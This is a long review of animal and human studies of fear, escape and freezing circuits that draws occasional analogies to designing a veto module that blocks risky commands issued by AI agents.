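When mice have learned that a cue means danger, the central amygdala, one of the amygdala's main output regions, helps choose between freezing and flight. In *A competitive inhibitory circuit for selection of active and passive fear responses*, Fadok, Krabbe and colleagues (2017) used a task in which mice switched between the two. They found that cells containing the signalling molecule corticotropin-releasing factor drive flight, while cells containing a different signalling molecule, somatostatin, start freezing. The two groups inhibit each other, so the more active one weakens the other, which helps produce a clear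 choice.

In 2016 Philip Tovote, Andreas Lüthi and colleagues traced a pathway for freezing from the central amygdala to the muscles. It works through disinhibition, in which a behaviour is released when the process that normally restrains it stops. Inhibitory signals from the amygdala free excitatory neurons in the ventrolateral PAG, which then activate cells in the medulla, at the base of the brain, that connect to the motor system. The team also found connections between this pathway and the circuits for flight.

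Related experiments in rats suggest that the amygdala can suppress freezing when running would work better. Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues (2018) silenced the basolateral amygdala, which sends signals to the central amygdala, and the rats froze even though they could have escaped. Activating cells in the central amygdala with the hormone oxytocin restored escape. Lüthi thought a similar balance could conceivably control fear in people, but *Switching between freezing and flight* (2017) notes that nobody had yet shown that the same cell types are involved.

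In both pairs, the competing circuits act against each other directly or through nearby connections. They could select a response without the central switch that Prescott and colleagues proposed, although these experiments don't rule out a role for the basal ganglia.

### Fear of heights without the primary visual cortex

An animal with a short defensive pathway through the midbrain may still need its cortex to respond to a threat. Shang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, tested this by removing the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. They placed male mice on an open platform 20 centimetres square and 30 centimetres high. Normal mice crept to the edge, stretched their heads over it and drew back, often trembling. The reaction depended on sight, because in the dark the animals' behaviour no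 longer changed with the platform's height.

The experiment had ten mice in each group. The mice without a primary visual cortex did worse at telling two settings apart in a separate memory test, which suggests the surgery had affected their vision. But on the platform, they avoided the edge and trembled about as much as intact mice. Temporarily silencing the area in another ten mice also made no difference compared with 11 controls.

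The team found that a route starting in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN) mattered more. This region receives signals directly from the retina and can suppress escape in other circumstances. Silencing it in 14 mice reduced their fear of the edge compared with 30 controls. In an experiment with eight mice per group, blocking only its connections to the PAG also reduced this fear but left learned fear of a place intact. When the researchers silenced the lateral and ventrolateral PAG, most mice kept moving forward until they fell off the platform or were hanging from its edge.

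These results show that mice new to heights can recognise the danger without the primary visual cortex. They don't show that the whole cortex is unnecessary, since other visual and frontal areas remained. Groups of ten could also be too small to detect a modest effect. Wei Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which inactivating the primary visual cortex slightly weakened reactions to looming discs. Their own tests don't establish whether the cortex contributes to fear that develops with experience.

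Unexpectedly, silencing the colliculus, or only its neurons that project to the lateral posterior thalamus, made mice more afraid of the edge. The pathway that makes a mouse freeze under a disc therefore seems to restrain its fear of heights, although the two dangers may activate different cells within it. With repeated exposure, mice quickly reacted less to the disc, but after one session on the platform they were more afraid in the next, even 30 days later. It isn't safe to generalise from one kind of threat to defence as a whole, and most experiments on escape have used overhead discs or unpleasant sounds.

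### A different threshold in a neighbouring species

Most of this research used laboratory mice. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, compared two closely related species of North American deer mice. *Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in dense vegetation, and *Peromyscus polionotus* lives in open fields. The researchers showed both species discs of varying contrast and counted the animals that escaped:

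| Contrast of the disc | *P. maniculatus* (dense vegetation) | *P. polionotus* (open fields) |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 (37%) | 12 of 41 (29%) |
| 72% | 24 of 25 (96%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| 100% | 25 of 27 (93%) | 22 of 32 (69%) |

The species differed most at medium contrast. At full contrast, most animals of both species escaped, but many of the open-field mice froze first. A threatening sound produced a similar difference. Twelve of 24 mice from dense vegetation escaped, compared with 1 of 19 from open fields.

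Neurons in the upper colliculus responded to contrast in the same way in both species, so better eyesight does not explain the difference in behaviour. The species differed in the dorsal PAG, where neural activity followed running speed in the mice from dense vegetation but not in the open-field mice. Stimulating this region with light made the dense-vegetation species speed up more often and the open-field species slow down more often. Baier and colleagues propose that stronger inhibition of the escape neurons raised the escape threshold in the open-field species. Natural selection could have favoured this change because a running mouse is easy to see on open ground. That would fit the cost-based rule, but the experiments didn't measure survival.

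Silencing the dorsal PAG in the mice from dense vegetation delayed their escapes until the timing resembled that of the other species, but didn't prevent them. Other pathways can probably trigger an escape without this region, so the PAG is a less complete final common path for defence than older stimulation and lesion studies suggested.

The experiments included a second species, but the setting was still artificial. In field studies cited by Stempel and colleagues, animals stop and start repeatedly as they work out a route to safety, while a laboratory mouse usually makes one short dash in a small arena. The experiments identify cells that can start or stop that dash, but they don't show how well the same escape thresholds would protect a mouse from a real predator.

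The experiments on deer mice are relevant to whether a veto module should separate its estimate of danger from its threshold for acting on that estimate. If the two are separate, engineers can adjust the threshold for a new setting without retraining the danger detector.

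## Experiments in mice on how the cortex suppresses and directs escape

The escape threshold differs between species of deer mice, but it can also change within a single animal, sometimes in 15 minutes. The pathway from the colliculus to the PAG starts the run, but other regions affect whether the animal runs and where it goes. One is the vLGN, the inhibitory region that contributes to the fear of heights.

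### An inhibitory gate over the colliculus

About 85% of the neurons in the vLGN are inhibitory, and many of them send fibres to the colliculus. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021) raised or lowered the activity of these neurons while mice watched a looming disc. When they stimulated the neurons with light in eight mice, the median share of trials in which a mouse escaped from a dark disc fell from 100% to zero, and the mice didn't freeze either. The stimulation still worked if it began after the disc had appeared, but it had much less effect once a mouse had started to run.

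Suppressing the same neurons made mice easier to frighten. Six mice given a drug that quietened only the inhibitory vLGN cells fled from faint discs in 81.9% of trials, compared with 37.3% for twelve mice given salt water. The drug acted for the whole session, and the treated mice also avoided open spaces, so general anxiety could have explained the difference. The researchers therefore used light to silence the neurons in another ten mice only while the disc was visible. Escape from faint discs still rose, from a median of 22.7% to 52.1%.

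The natural activity of the vLGN's fibres in the colliculus was highest when the mouse was in its shelter and fell as the mouse moved away. It also fell after a mouse had seen a frightening disc, then recovered once the mouse had become used to discs. The stimulation experiment blocked escape completely, but light drives many neurons at once, so the result doesn't show that natural activity ever suppresses escape completely.

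The vLGN seems to suppress mainly escape from visual threats. When Fratzl and colleagues used light to stimulate the vLGN's fibres inside the colliculus, escape from discs of medium contrast fell from 70.8% to 29.6%. Escape from a sound fell only from 52.4% to 43.1%, and with seven mice that difference could be due to chance. The stimulation suppressed colliculus neurons that responded to sights but had no effect, on average, on those that responded only to sounds. It also slowed the animals' running from both kinds of threat, possibly because some of the light reached the PAG.

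### Learning to ignore a harmless disc

Many animals react less to a threat after meeting it repeatedly without harm, a change called habituation. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* notes that its speed, duration and dependence on place vary widely between species and stimuli, and infers that several mechanisms produce it.

*Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* reports that mice can quickly learn not to flee from a threat, and that the effect lasts. The mice had first lived alone for at least two days, which made them unusually ready to flee. Without training, such mice escaped from a dark disc in 125 of 132 trials. To train the mice, the researchers put each one behind a partition that hid the shelter and blocked the way to it, then showed it the disc 24 times, once every 40 seconds, with gradually increasing contrast. After the partition was removed, 59 trained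 mice did not flee from the dark disc in 171 of 177 tests, and none of them froze. Four mice tested two weeks after training ignored the disc every time.

The gradual increase in contrast was unnecessary. Eight mice that saw only dark discs behind the partition later fled in one of 24 tests.

A recent escape, on the other hand, could block the learning. The researchers let some mice flee from three discs before training and compared them with mice that went straight into it:

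| Escapes before training | Mice | Tests in which mice fled after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| About a day earlier | 6 | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Within the previous 12 minutes | 6 | 13 of 18 (72%) |

The mice that had already fled saw more discs in total than the others, so a lack of exposure can't explain why they learned less. The researchers suggest that fleeing makes the escape pathway easier to excite for a short time. The smaller effect after a day fits that idea, but the groups were small and the experiment included no recordings from the pathway.

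A veto module can also make it harder to learn which of its blocks are false alarms. If it blocks every command of a certain kind, nobody sees what those commands would have done, so even a long record of blocks can't show whether they were justified. Engineers could get that evidence by running the blocked commands in an isolated copy of the system. The partition served a similar purpose by keeping the mouse in place while the disc appeared and disappeared without harming it.

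### What the cortex contributes

In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) used the partition method to find which parts of the brain this learning requires. They focused on the higher visual areas, which lie next to the primary visual cortex and combine sight with information about place and past experience. They silenced these areas at three stages.

Silencing the higher visual areas made no difference in untrained mice, which fled from the disc as usual. Silencing them during training prevented the mice from learning to ignore the disc. Seven mice whose higher visual areas were silenced whenever a disc appeared still fled in later tests, while six control mice rarely did. After training, silencing again made no difference, and eight mice continued to ignore the disc. With only eight mice, a small effect could have gone undetected, but the large effect during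 training shows that the method did disrupt the cortex. In a slower procedure, mice could reach the shelter and took several days to stop fleeing. Silencing the areas with a drug prevented learning there too.

The higher visual areas send fibres to both the vLGN and the colliculus. Silencing the fibres to the vLGN during training prevented learning, whereas silencing those to the colliculus did not. Learning also did not require the fibres from the primary visual cortex to the vLGN. The cortex therefore seems to change the escape response by acting on the vLGN gate rather than through its direct connection to the colliculus.

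These results apply to sight, but the cortex also matters for defences against sounds. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues* that mice need their auditory cortex to freeze and flee when a sound grows louder as if something were approaching. The cortex can therefore be necessary for starting some defences as well as for learning to suppress others.

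### Where the memory lies

If trained mice can ignore the disc without their higher visual areas, the memory must be stored elsewhere. The vLGN was the obvious candidate. When Mederos and colleagues silenced it in nine trained mice, they started fleeing again, then went back to ignoring the disc as soon as the silencing ended. But silencing the vLGN also makes untrained mice more likely to flee, so this test alone couldn't show that the memory was stored there.

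The researchers then targeted the vLGN cells that receive signals from the higher visual areas. Activating these cells in six untrained mice suppressed escape, as if the animals had already learned. Killing these cells before training impaired learning. Killing the vLGN cells that receive signals from the primary visual cortex had no effect, even though there were more of them.

Researchers recorded from the same neurons in nine mice throughout training. Of 520 vLGN neurons that responded to the disc, 29% responded more strongly afterwards, 58% stayed the same and 13% responded less. Most of the cells that the higher visual areas excited became more responsive. In a further experiment, the stronger response of such cells persisted even when the researchers switched off the signals from the cortex. This is good evidence that the vLGN itself had changed and was not just receiving stronger input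 from the cortex.

The change happens at the synapses where other inhibitory neurons hold these cells back. Mederos and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. During training, the cells receive signals about the disc from the retina and further signals from the higher visual areas.
2. This activity makes them release endocannabinoids, signalling molecules that act on the same receptors as cannabis.
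3. The endocannabinoids travel backwards across the synapse and make the inhibitory neurons on the other side less likely to release their own transmitter, an effect that lasts.
4. With less inhibition, the vLGN cells respond more strongly to the next disc and suppress the colliculus.

The mouse stops fleeing, in other words, because the gate has lost some of its own inhibition.

Several experiments support this account. Drugs that stopped endocannabinoid production in the vLGN, or blocked the endocannabinoid receptor, prevented mice from learning. The drugs that stopped production had no effect on escape before training, so they weren't simply making the animals more fearful. A drug that activated the receptor suppressed escape for a long time without training. In slices of brain from trained mice, inhibitory signals reached the relevant cells less often but were as large as before, which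 points to a change in the neurons that send them. The researchers haven't identified all of those neurons, and they expect that changes in other regions, including the colliculus and PAG, also contribute to the learning.

The cortex trains the gate, which then works without it. This differs from the extinction experiments that Prescott and colleagues reviewed, in which damage to the frontal cortex brought a learned fear back at full strength. The two arrangements would fail differently in a machine. If a capable system has to silence a false alarm every time, the alarm returns when that system breaks down. An exception stored in the gate survives that breakdown, but it also persists if it was created by mistake or if the danger later becomes real.

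Auto mode's second stage resembles the first arrangement because it examines each flagged command anew. A permanent rule that allows a particular command resembles the second arrangement. The rule is faster, but somebody has to notice when it is no longer safe.

### How far the exception extends

*Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* found that mice that had learned to ignore a disc still responded to other threats. They fled from a loud noise in 11 of 12 trials and retreated from a live cricket about as often as untrained mice did. Both tests took place where they had learned to ignore the disc, so the mice hadn't just come to regard the place as safe.

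Whether mice ignore a familiar threat can still depend on their surroundings. Qi, Treloar and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Context Modulates Habituation of Visually Evoked Defensive Behavior*, showed mice a small disc that swept across a screen like a cruising bird, which usually makes them freeze. After 130 sweeps in nine minutes, the mice froze in only 8 of 27 trials in the same arena. In an arena with different walls and flooring, they froze in 24 of 27, about as often as untrained mice. Mice returned to the training arena mostly ignored the disc again.

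Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, found a much broader exception. They showed mice an expanding disc repeatedly on six consecutive days, with no shelter available. Afterwards, the mice stayed calm even in a different room with new walls, flooring and smells.

| Experiment | Training | Shortest proven duration | With a changed stimulus | In a changed place |
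|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* | 24 expanding discs in 16 minutes | Two weeks | Mice fled from noise and retreated from a cricket | Not tested |
| Qi and colleagues | 130 sweeping discs in nine minutes | One week | Mice ignored a disc moving in a new direction | Freezing returned |
| Conway and colleagues | Expanding discs on six days | Three weeks | Not tested | Mice stayed calm |

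The last two experiments used different stimuli and different amounts of training, so comparing them can't show why one exception was tied to a place and the other was not. Longer or more widely spaced training is one possible reason. Qi and colleagues note that in earlier research the training schedule affected whether habituation carried over to new surroundings.

Conway and colleagues also reversed the exception in a single session by giving trained mice a foot shock while the disc was expanding. The next day, the mice froze at the disc again but didn't run for shelter. A shock without the disc didn't have this effect. The full procedure also didn't make the mice fear a disc that darkened without expanding, which had never frightened them. Some of the original fear of the expanding disc had apparently survived the training.

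The restored freezing depended on different cells from the original freezing. Calcium signals in the deep colliculus and dorsal PAG had faded during training, and they stayed weak when the freezing returned. Silencing cells in the lower (ventral) hippocampus that had been active when the mice first saw the disc prevented the restored freezing but had no effect on the original freezing. Another marker of neural activity recovered in the midbrain, so the midbrain may still have played some part. If the same can happen in software, deleting an exception won't necessarily restore the module's earlier behaviour, so engineers should retest the module afterwards.

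### Steering an escape that the midbrain starts

When a threat does trigger escape, the cortex can help determine where the mouse runs. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Brain circuit that converts spatial goals to escape actions discovered* (2022) describes experiments by Dario Campagner, Ruben Vale, Tiago Branco and colleagues on the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation. The team recorded from this area and the colliculus at the same time while mice heard a threatening sound. The retrosplenial cortex computes the direction of the shelter and sends it to the colliculus, which turns the animal's head that way. When the researchers disrupted the connection, frightened mice still ran, but in random directions.

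When the arena contained a second, identical shelter with a closed entrance, activity in the retrosplenial cortex represented both shelters, but activity in the colliculus represented only the open one. The colliculus therefore does not simply copy what the cortex sends it. The cortex may keep track of several destinations, and the colliculus may select the useful one.

The mouse updates its sense of the shelter's direction as it explores, so this direction is among the information the brain keeps ready for a fast escape, but it can be out of date. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes mice that ran to where they remembered the shelter being and stopped there, although the experimenters had moved it. An automatic fallback that restores a computer system to its last safe state carries a similar risk if the record of that state is old. Someone also has to decide whether the agent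 may choose the safe state, because choosing it would give the agent some control over the override.

### Hunger and the threshold

A hungry animal loses more by leaving food behind, so hunger raises C in the cost rule, and with it the escape threshold. As the rule predicts, fasted crayfish flip their tails to escape from an overhead shape less often than fed ones, according to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*.

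Hungry mice also take more risks. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, a noisy artificial "monster" charged at mice that crossed an invisible line on their way to a drop of sweet liquid. Sated mice collected almost no rewards once the monster was present, while hungry mice kept collecting some. In *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, mice that had fasted for 24 hours spent more time than fed mice on the exposed arms of a raised maze, although they travelled no farther.

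*Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off* reports that a tone that mice had learned to associate with foot shocks suppressed their feeding even after a 24-hour fast.

These studies measured how much risk mice accepted for food or in exposed places, which is only indirect evidence about the threshold for escape. Hunger can also affect perception. In young zebrafish, food deprivation makes more visual cells respond to small, food-like objects, which may make the fish more likely to approach something than to flee from it. If a veto module keeps its threshold separate from its estimate of danger, an urgent deadline can raise the threshold without lowering the estimated danger of a command.

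### When adversity lowers the threshold

Experience can also make an animal flee from something that has never harmed it. In *Prefrontal control of superior colliculus modulates innate escape behavior following adversity*, male mice shared an arena with a small toy beetle that moved erratically. Some later received inescapable foot shocks in a separate box. When they met the beetle again one week and three weeks after the shocks, they fled from it more often than before. They also began to flee while it was farther away, but only if they could see it coming. Thirteen mice that spent time in the box without shocks did not change in this way.

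The researchers traced the change to neurons in the prefrontal cortex that send branches to both the colliculus and the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Silencing these neurons in ten mice during the shocks kept the escape distance from growing. The effect on the number of escapes was less clear, because it appeared only when the researchers compared each mouse with its own earlier behaviour.

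The researchers also stimulated the branches in the colliculus of eight mice that had received no shocks. This produced more escapes when the beetle was 10 or 20 centimetres away but almost none when it was 60 centimetres away. The pathway therefore makes escape from a nearby object more likely but does not start an escape by itself. The researchers silenced these neurons only during the shocks, so the experiment does not show whether the change continues to depend on them.

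The shocks contained no information about the beetle. A company could make the same mistake if, after a serious incident, it lowered the veto threshold for every command its agents issue, including kinds unrelated to the damage.

These experiments suggest that designers of a veto module must decide who may retrain its alarm, on what evidence, and how narrowly each exception should apply. A hundred harmless deletions in a test folder might justify an exception for that folder, for all test folders, or for deletion in general. The agent trying to delete the files is a poor choice to decide which.

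## Human laboratory studies of threat and choice

Unlike mice, people can report how frightened they are and weigh a shock against money, so researchers have put volunteers in brain scanners to play games in which a predator hunts them. These studies measure the trade-offs in a decision closely, but researchers can rarely switch off a person's brain region to see what it does.

### A predator in a maze

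In 2007, Dean Mobbs, Demis Hassabis and colleagues at University College London had 14 volunteers steer a blue triangle through a maze on a screen. A grey circle wandered around for a few seconds, then flashed red and became a predator that chased the triangle. Before each chase, the volunteers learned whether capture would bring one electric shock or three. In control rounds without shocks, they copied the movements of a triangle from an earlier chase. This let the researchers separate the effects of being hunted from those of steering.

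When the predator was far away, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps people compare options. As the predator closed in, activity rose in the periaqueductal gray (PAG). The PAG was more active when the volunteers expected three shocks, and in people who reported more dread or less confidence that they could escape.

This shift fits the predatory imminence continuum, in which defences change as danger gets closer, but it doesn't show that the PAG took control from the cortex. The volunteers kept steering throughout. When they escaped, they had evaded the three-shock predator for an average of 24.2 seconds and the one-shock predator for 19.4 seconds, so greater PAG activity wasn't accompanied by worse steering.

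*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (Badarnee, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews a follow-up study in which people made more steering errors as capture became certain. They also reported the most panic at those moments, and the panic rose with PAG activity. In another task in the review, people could prevent a shock by pressing a button within 240 milliseconds of a signal, and having this option reduced panic-like reactions.

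The same review covers police recruits who had to decide whether to shoot and received a shock for each mistake. PAG activity just before the decision correlated with the speed of correct shots but not of mistaken ones. Badarnee and colleagues interpret the correct shots as deliberate avoidance and the mistaken ones as panic. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the chase studies, in which PAG activity accompanied panic. The PAG may become active before many kinds of urgent action.

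### Predators that attack early or late

Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018), in *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, studied the decision to flee. In each of 96 trials, a triangle representing the volunteer waited near the exit of a runway while a predator approached slowly from the far end. At some point the predator sped up and attacked. Escape was then impossible, however quickly the volunteer reacted, so the volunteer had to leave before the attack began.

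The predator's colour showed whether it tended to attack early, late or in between, although the exact point varied. Volunteers earned more money the longer they waited. If the predator caught them, they lost the money from that trial and, in the shock trials, also received one or two shocks.

The best time to leave follows from the same reasoning as the C/L rule. Waiting earns r per second. After t seconds, an attack would cost the volunteer the rt earned so far, plus the shock, which is as bad as losing a sum S. Let h be the chance per second that a predator that has not yet attacked will do so. The volunteer should leave when

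h > r/(rt + S).

Suppose waiting earns 10 cents a second and one shock is as bad as losing $1. If attacks come after 4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, the best time to leave is after about 2.2 seconds. Doubling the harm from the shock brings this forward to 1.9 seconds. If attacks come after 10 seconds on average, with the same standard deviation, doubling the harm brings the best time forward from 8.0 to 7.8 seconds. With these invented figures, someone who calculated perfectly would change their leaving time slightly more for the early attacker when the harm doubled.

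The 28 volunteers, by contrast, left sooner to avoid two shocks than one, but only when the predator attacked late. They also rated late attackers as harder to escape when the threat was two shocks, although the predators behaved the same way. Qi and colleagues concluded that people considered the size of the danger only when they had time to plan. This is plausible, but people also have less room to leave sooner when the predator attacks early, and 28 volunteers may be too few to detect a shift of a fraction of a second.

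The researchers also examined brain activity in the two seconds before each decision to flee. To judge how well people timed their escapes, they built a model that learned each predator's habits from experience. It calculated the best moment to flee, given how much each person valued money and disliked shocks.

| | Early attackers | Late attackers |
|---|---|---|
| More active than in trials without money or shocks | PAG, midcingulate cortex | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate cortex, hippocampus |
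| More active with two shocks than with one | PAG | Amygdala, hippocampus |
| More active when people timed their escape well (main region) | Midcingulate cortex | Hippocampus |

The two cingulate areas lie on the inner surface of the brain's hemispheres. The midcingulate cortex helps connect goals to movements, and the posterior cingulate cortex contributes to decisions about risk. Qi and colleagues call the regions in the early-attack column "reactive fear" circuits and those in the late-attack column "cognitive fear" circuits.

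The PAG responded to the size of the shock from an early attacker, even though the volunteers' decisions didn't measurably change. A threat can therefore affect a defensive region without measurably affecting the choice. The reactive circuits also included the midcingulate cortex, whose activity was linked to the PAG's, so fast decisions did not bypass the cortex.

"Fast" is also relative. The predator attacked after roughly 4 to 10 seconds, and the volunteers knew its type in advance, whereas a mouse under a looming disc often runs within half a second, with no such warning.

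### How separate the two circuits are

Later studies only partly support the division between reactive and cognitive fear. In *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, activity in the brainstem and midcingulate cortex rose as a threat approached, as the division predicts. But no region became more active as the threat moved away.

In *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, Vieira and Olsson (2022) asked 49 people whether they would help a stranger avoid shocks when helping carried a 70% risk that both of them would receive shocks. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, two supposedly reactive regions, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, were more active when the shock was several seconds away than when it was about to happen.

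People had the same amount of time to decide in both cases. In the runway experiment, by contrast, an early attack brought the danger closer and left less time to think, so the results can't separate the two effects. The brain may also handle deciding whether to help a stranger differently from deciding when to run.

*A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, a study of 220 people, found that the PAG and several areas of the cortex were active together whether the expected threat was certain or uncertain. In *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, volunteers waited for a shock while watching either a countdown or random numbers that gave no clue to the timing. This study also found no evidence for a strict division of labour, in this case between the amygdala and nearby structures.

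The prefrontal activity when a predator is far away may reflect an estimate of safety rather than planning. Tashjian, Cussen and colleagues (2025), in *Subregions in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex integrate threat and protective information*, argue that this area estimates how safe a person is from both the threat and the person's ability to protect themselves. On that account, its activity may fall as a predator approaches because the person is less safe.

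People can change course even during a quick escape. In two virtual-reality experiments reported in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, people gathered fruit while threats approached. When a fast threat kept coming, those who had started to flee failed to reach the shelter in 14.2% of cases in one experiment and 23.2% in the other. When the threat turned away, the figures rose to 63.9% and 37.2%. Many people apparently changed their destination on the way, as a good fallback would change if the danger passed.

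### When expected punishment makes acting harder

A threat can also bias a choice. Psychologists distinguish between learning what each action achieves (instrumental learning) and learning what a situation predicts (Pavlovian learning). A Pavlovian prediction of reward encourages approach, while a prediction of punishment usually discourages action, even when acting would help.

*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* (Dorfman and Gershman, 2019) describes an experiment in which a cup of food moved away from newborn chicks when they approached it. The chicks could get the food only by walking away from the cup, and they struggled to learn this. *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* calls such errors "Pavlovian misbehavior."

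Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, tested people for the same kind of bias. In the study, 47 adults saw each of four abstract pictures 60 times. Two pictures offered the chance to win £1, and two carried the risk of losing £1. Within each pair, one picture required pressing a button and the other required not pressing it. They had to learn these rules by trial and error, and the right response produced the better outcome 80% of the time.

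| Possible outcome | Right response | Effect of the Pavlovian bias |
|---|---|---|
| Win £1 | Press | Helps |
| Win £1 | Hold back | Hinders |
| Lose £1 | Press | Hinders |
| Lose £1 | Hold back | Helps |

People learned to press more successfully when they could win money than when they had to avoid losing it, and the reverse was true for learning to hold back. Overall, they learned equally well from wins and losses, so a general difficulty learning from punishment doesn't explain the pattern.

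The best-fitting model added a Pavlovian term to the learned value of each action. In simplified form,

weight of acting = Q(act) + bV(state),

while the weight of waiting is just Q(wait). Q is what the person has learned to expect from an action, V is what the situation predicts whatever the person does, and b is the strength of the bias. A negative V lowers the weight of acting. The full model also includes a constant preference for pressing, some random errors, and a rule that makes the option with more weight more likely but not certain.

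Suppose Q(act) is 0.6, Q(wait) is 0.4 and b is 0.5. Without the bias, the person should act. If the state has a value of −0.5, the weight of acting falls to 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 for waiting. If the state's value is only −0.1, the weight of acting is 0.55, so the person still favours acting. The preference switches at a state value of −0.4.

The bias can persist after someone has learned the right response. A person who always pressed correctly to avoid a loss still lost money a fifth of the time, so the picture continued to predict loss and discourage pressing. Only 26 of the 47 people met the researchers' standard for learning all four rules.

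This kind of bias is weaker than a veto because a large enough advantage to acting can overcome it. In the example, a state value of −0.5 no longer prevents action once Q(act) exceeds 0.65. Both a bias and a veto can cause harm when doing nothing is dangerous, for instance when an agent must run a command to stop a data leak.

The experiment doesn't connect this bias to the brain's fast threat circuits. The punishment was a loss of money, and brain scans of 30 of the participants during the task didn't reveal a region that could account for the Pavlovian effect. Some of the effect may also come from how people learn. Dorfman and Gershman cite research by Swart and colleagues in which people learned faster from rewards for acting than from rewards for holding back.

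### When the bias becomes stronger or weaker

A fixed bias would be costly for someone who had already learned what to do. Dorfman and Gershman proposed that the brain adjusts its strength according to how much control a person has. If actions make no difference to the outcome, a simple prediction based on the situation works as well as a more complex one that includes the action, and is less likely to mistake chance for a pattern. Their model combines the two:

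value of acting = (1 − w) × instrumental value + w × Pavlovian value.

The weight w rises when the simpler prediction is doing better.

Two online experiments tested the idea. After nearly a third of recruits were excluded for poor performance, 185 people remained in the first and 129 in the second. One coloured shape usually rewarded pressing a key and another usually rewarded holding back. Pressing for a third shape brought a reward 80% of the time when control was high and 50% when it was low. In both experiments, people showed a stronger bias towards pressing when control was low, and the bias faded with practice.

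The differences were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. The experiments also used only rewards, so they don't show that a lack of control strengthens the bias against acting under threat. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* predicts that it would, but that prediction comes from a computer simulation.

In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated agent a separate fear system that learned only where pain occurred. Later rewards could not erase this memory. The fear system favoured withdrawal, and its influence rose with the size of the agent's recent prediction errors, a rough measure of uncertainty. It is a simple form of the artificial fear that engineers have tried in trained agents.

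The agent had to cross a grid with painful squares to reach a reward. A moderate fixed level of fear reduced the pain it suffered but made it slower to reach the reward. With a very high fixed level, it did badly on both measures because it wandered for so long without finding the reward. A level that fell as the agent learned was almost as safe as the best fixed level and much more efficient. The researchers tuned this flexible system separately for each environment, so the result shows only that a good setting exists.

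They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed colour, and the person had to touch it or pull their hand away to avoid a painful shock. For two of the four colours, the choice made no difference in the first half of the session but mattered in the second. Direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of this change, but a model with a flexible bias fit the data better than one with a fixed bias.

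This is weak support for the theory. Uncertainty only decreased during the session, so the flexible part of the model could have captured practice or growing familiarity with the shocks. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also make some outcomes less certain over time, and that a single system with a stronger dislike of punishment might behave similarly.

The two theories make different predictions about a shock that is certain to come whatever the person does. Dorfman and Gershman's model gives the Pavlovian response more weight because the person has no control. Mahajan and colleagues' model gives it less because the shock is expected, so the prediction errors disappear. An experiment that varied control and predictability separately could distinguish between the theories.

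### The limits of scanners and mild shocks

Most of the brain evidence in these studies is correlational, so it can't show whether activity in the PAG starts an escape. Qi and colleagues called for tests with drugs or magnetic brain stimulation to find out what the circuits do.

Brain stimulation provides some causal evidence in people. Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues (2023) note in *Human threat circuits* that electrical stimulation of the dorsal PAG produces feelings of panic. Mahajan and colleagues cite a study in which weak electrical stimulation of the side of the prefrontal cortex changed the Pavlovian bias under punishment. Neither result shows that the PAG makes the ordinary decisions in the chase and runway games.

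The PAG is also hard to image because it is small and, as Bertram and colleagues explain, heartbeat and breathing add a lot of noise to signals near the brainstem. Researchers can correct for some of this noise, but they also blur the images to reduce it. An earlier analysis of 99 of the 220 people in the threat-anticipation study used a 6-millimetre filter, wide enough to mix signals from neighbouring parts of the PAG. The 2007 maze study warned against firm conclusions about which part of the PAG was active, so human scans can't yet confirm the division between escape and freezing that researchers found in rodents.

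Scans are also too slow to show whether a fast alarm acts before the cortex does. Guitart-Masip and colleagues recorded one image every 4.1 seconds, and blood flow changes seconds after neurons fire. A mouse can detect a disc and reach its shelter in less time.

Ethical rules also limit how frightening an experiment can be. Qi and colleagues adjusted the shocks until each volunteer found them unpleasant but not painful, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 10. The jellyfish experiment used stronger shocks, set at 80% of the most each person would tolerate. Both groups of volunteers had agreed to the shocks and knew they would not be injured. Real danger might make the alarm much stronger or change which system controls behaviour.

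The go/no-go experiments raise the question of which harms should only count against an action and which should make a veto module block it. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) suggests that reward can make up for some harms, but that severe injury is better treated as a fixed limit. An agent might therefore weigh a slow or expensive command against its benefits, while a veto module blocks any command that would delete the only copy of a database.

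## Clinical evidence on phobia and other persistent false alarms

Phobias can show what happens when an alarm stays wrong for years, while laboratory studies of fear usually last only from an hour to a few weeks. A specific phobia is an intense fear of a particular kind of object or situation, such as spiders, heights or flying. The DSM-5, the current American diagnostic manual, requires the symptoms to last at least six months and interfere with daily life, according to *The efficacy of augmented reality exposure therapy*.

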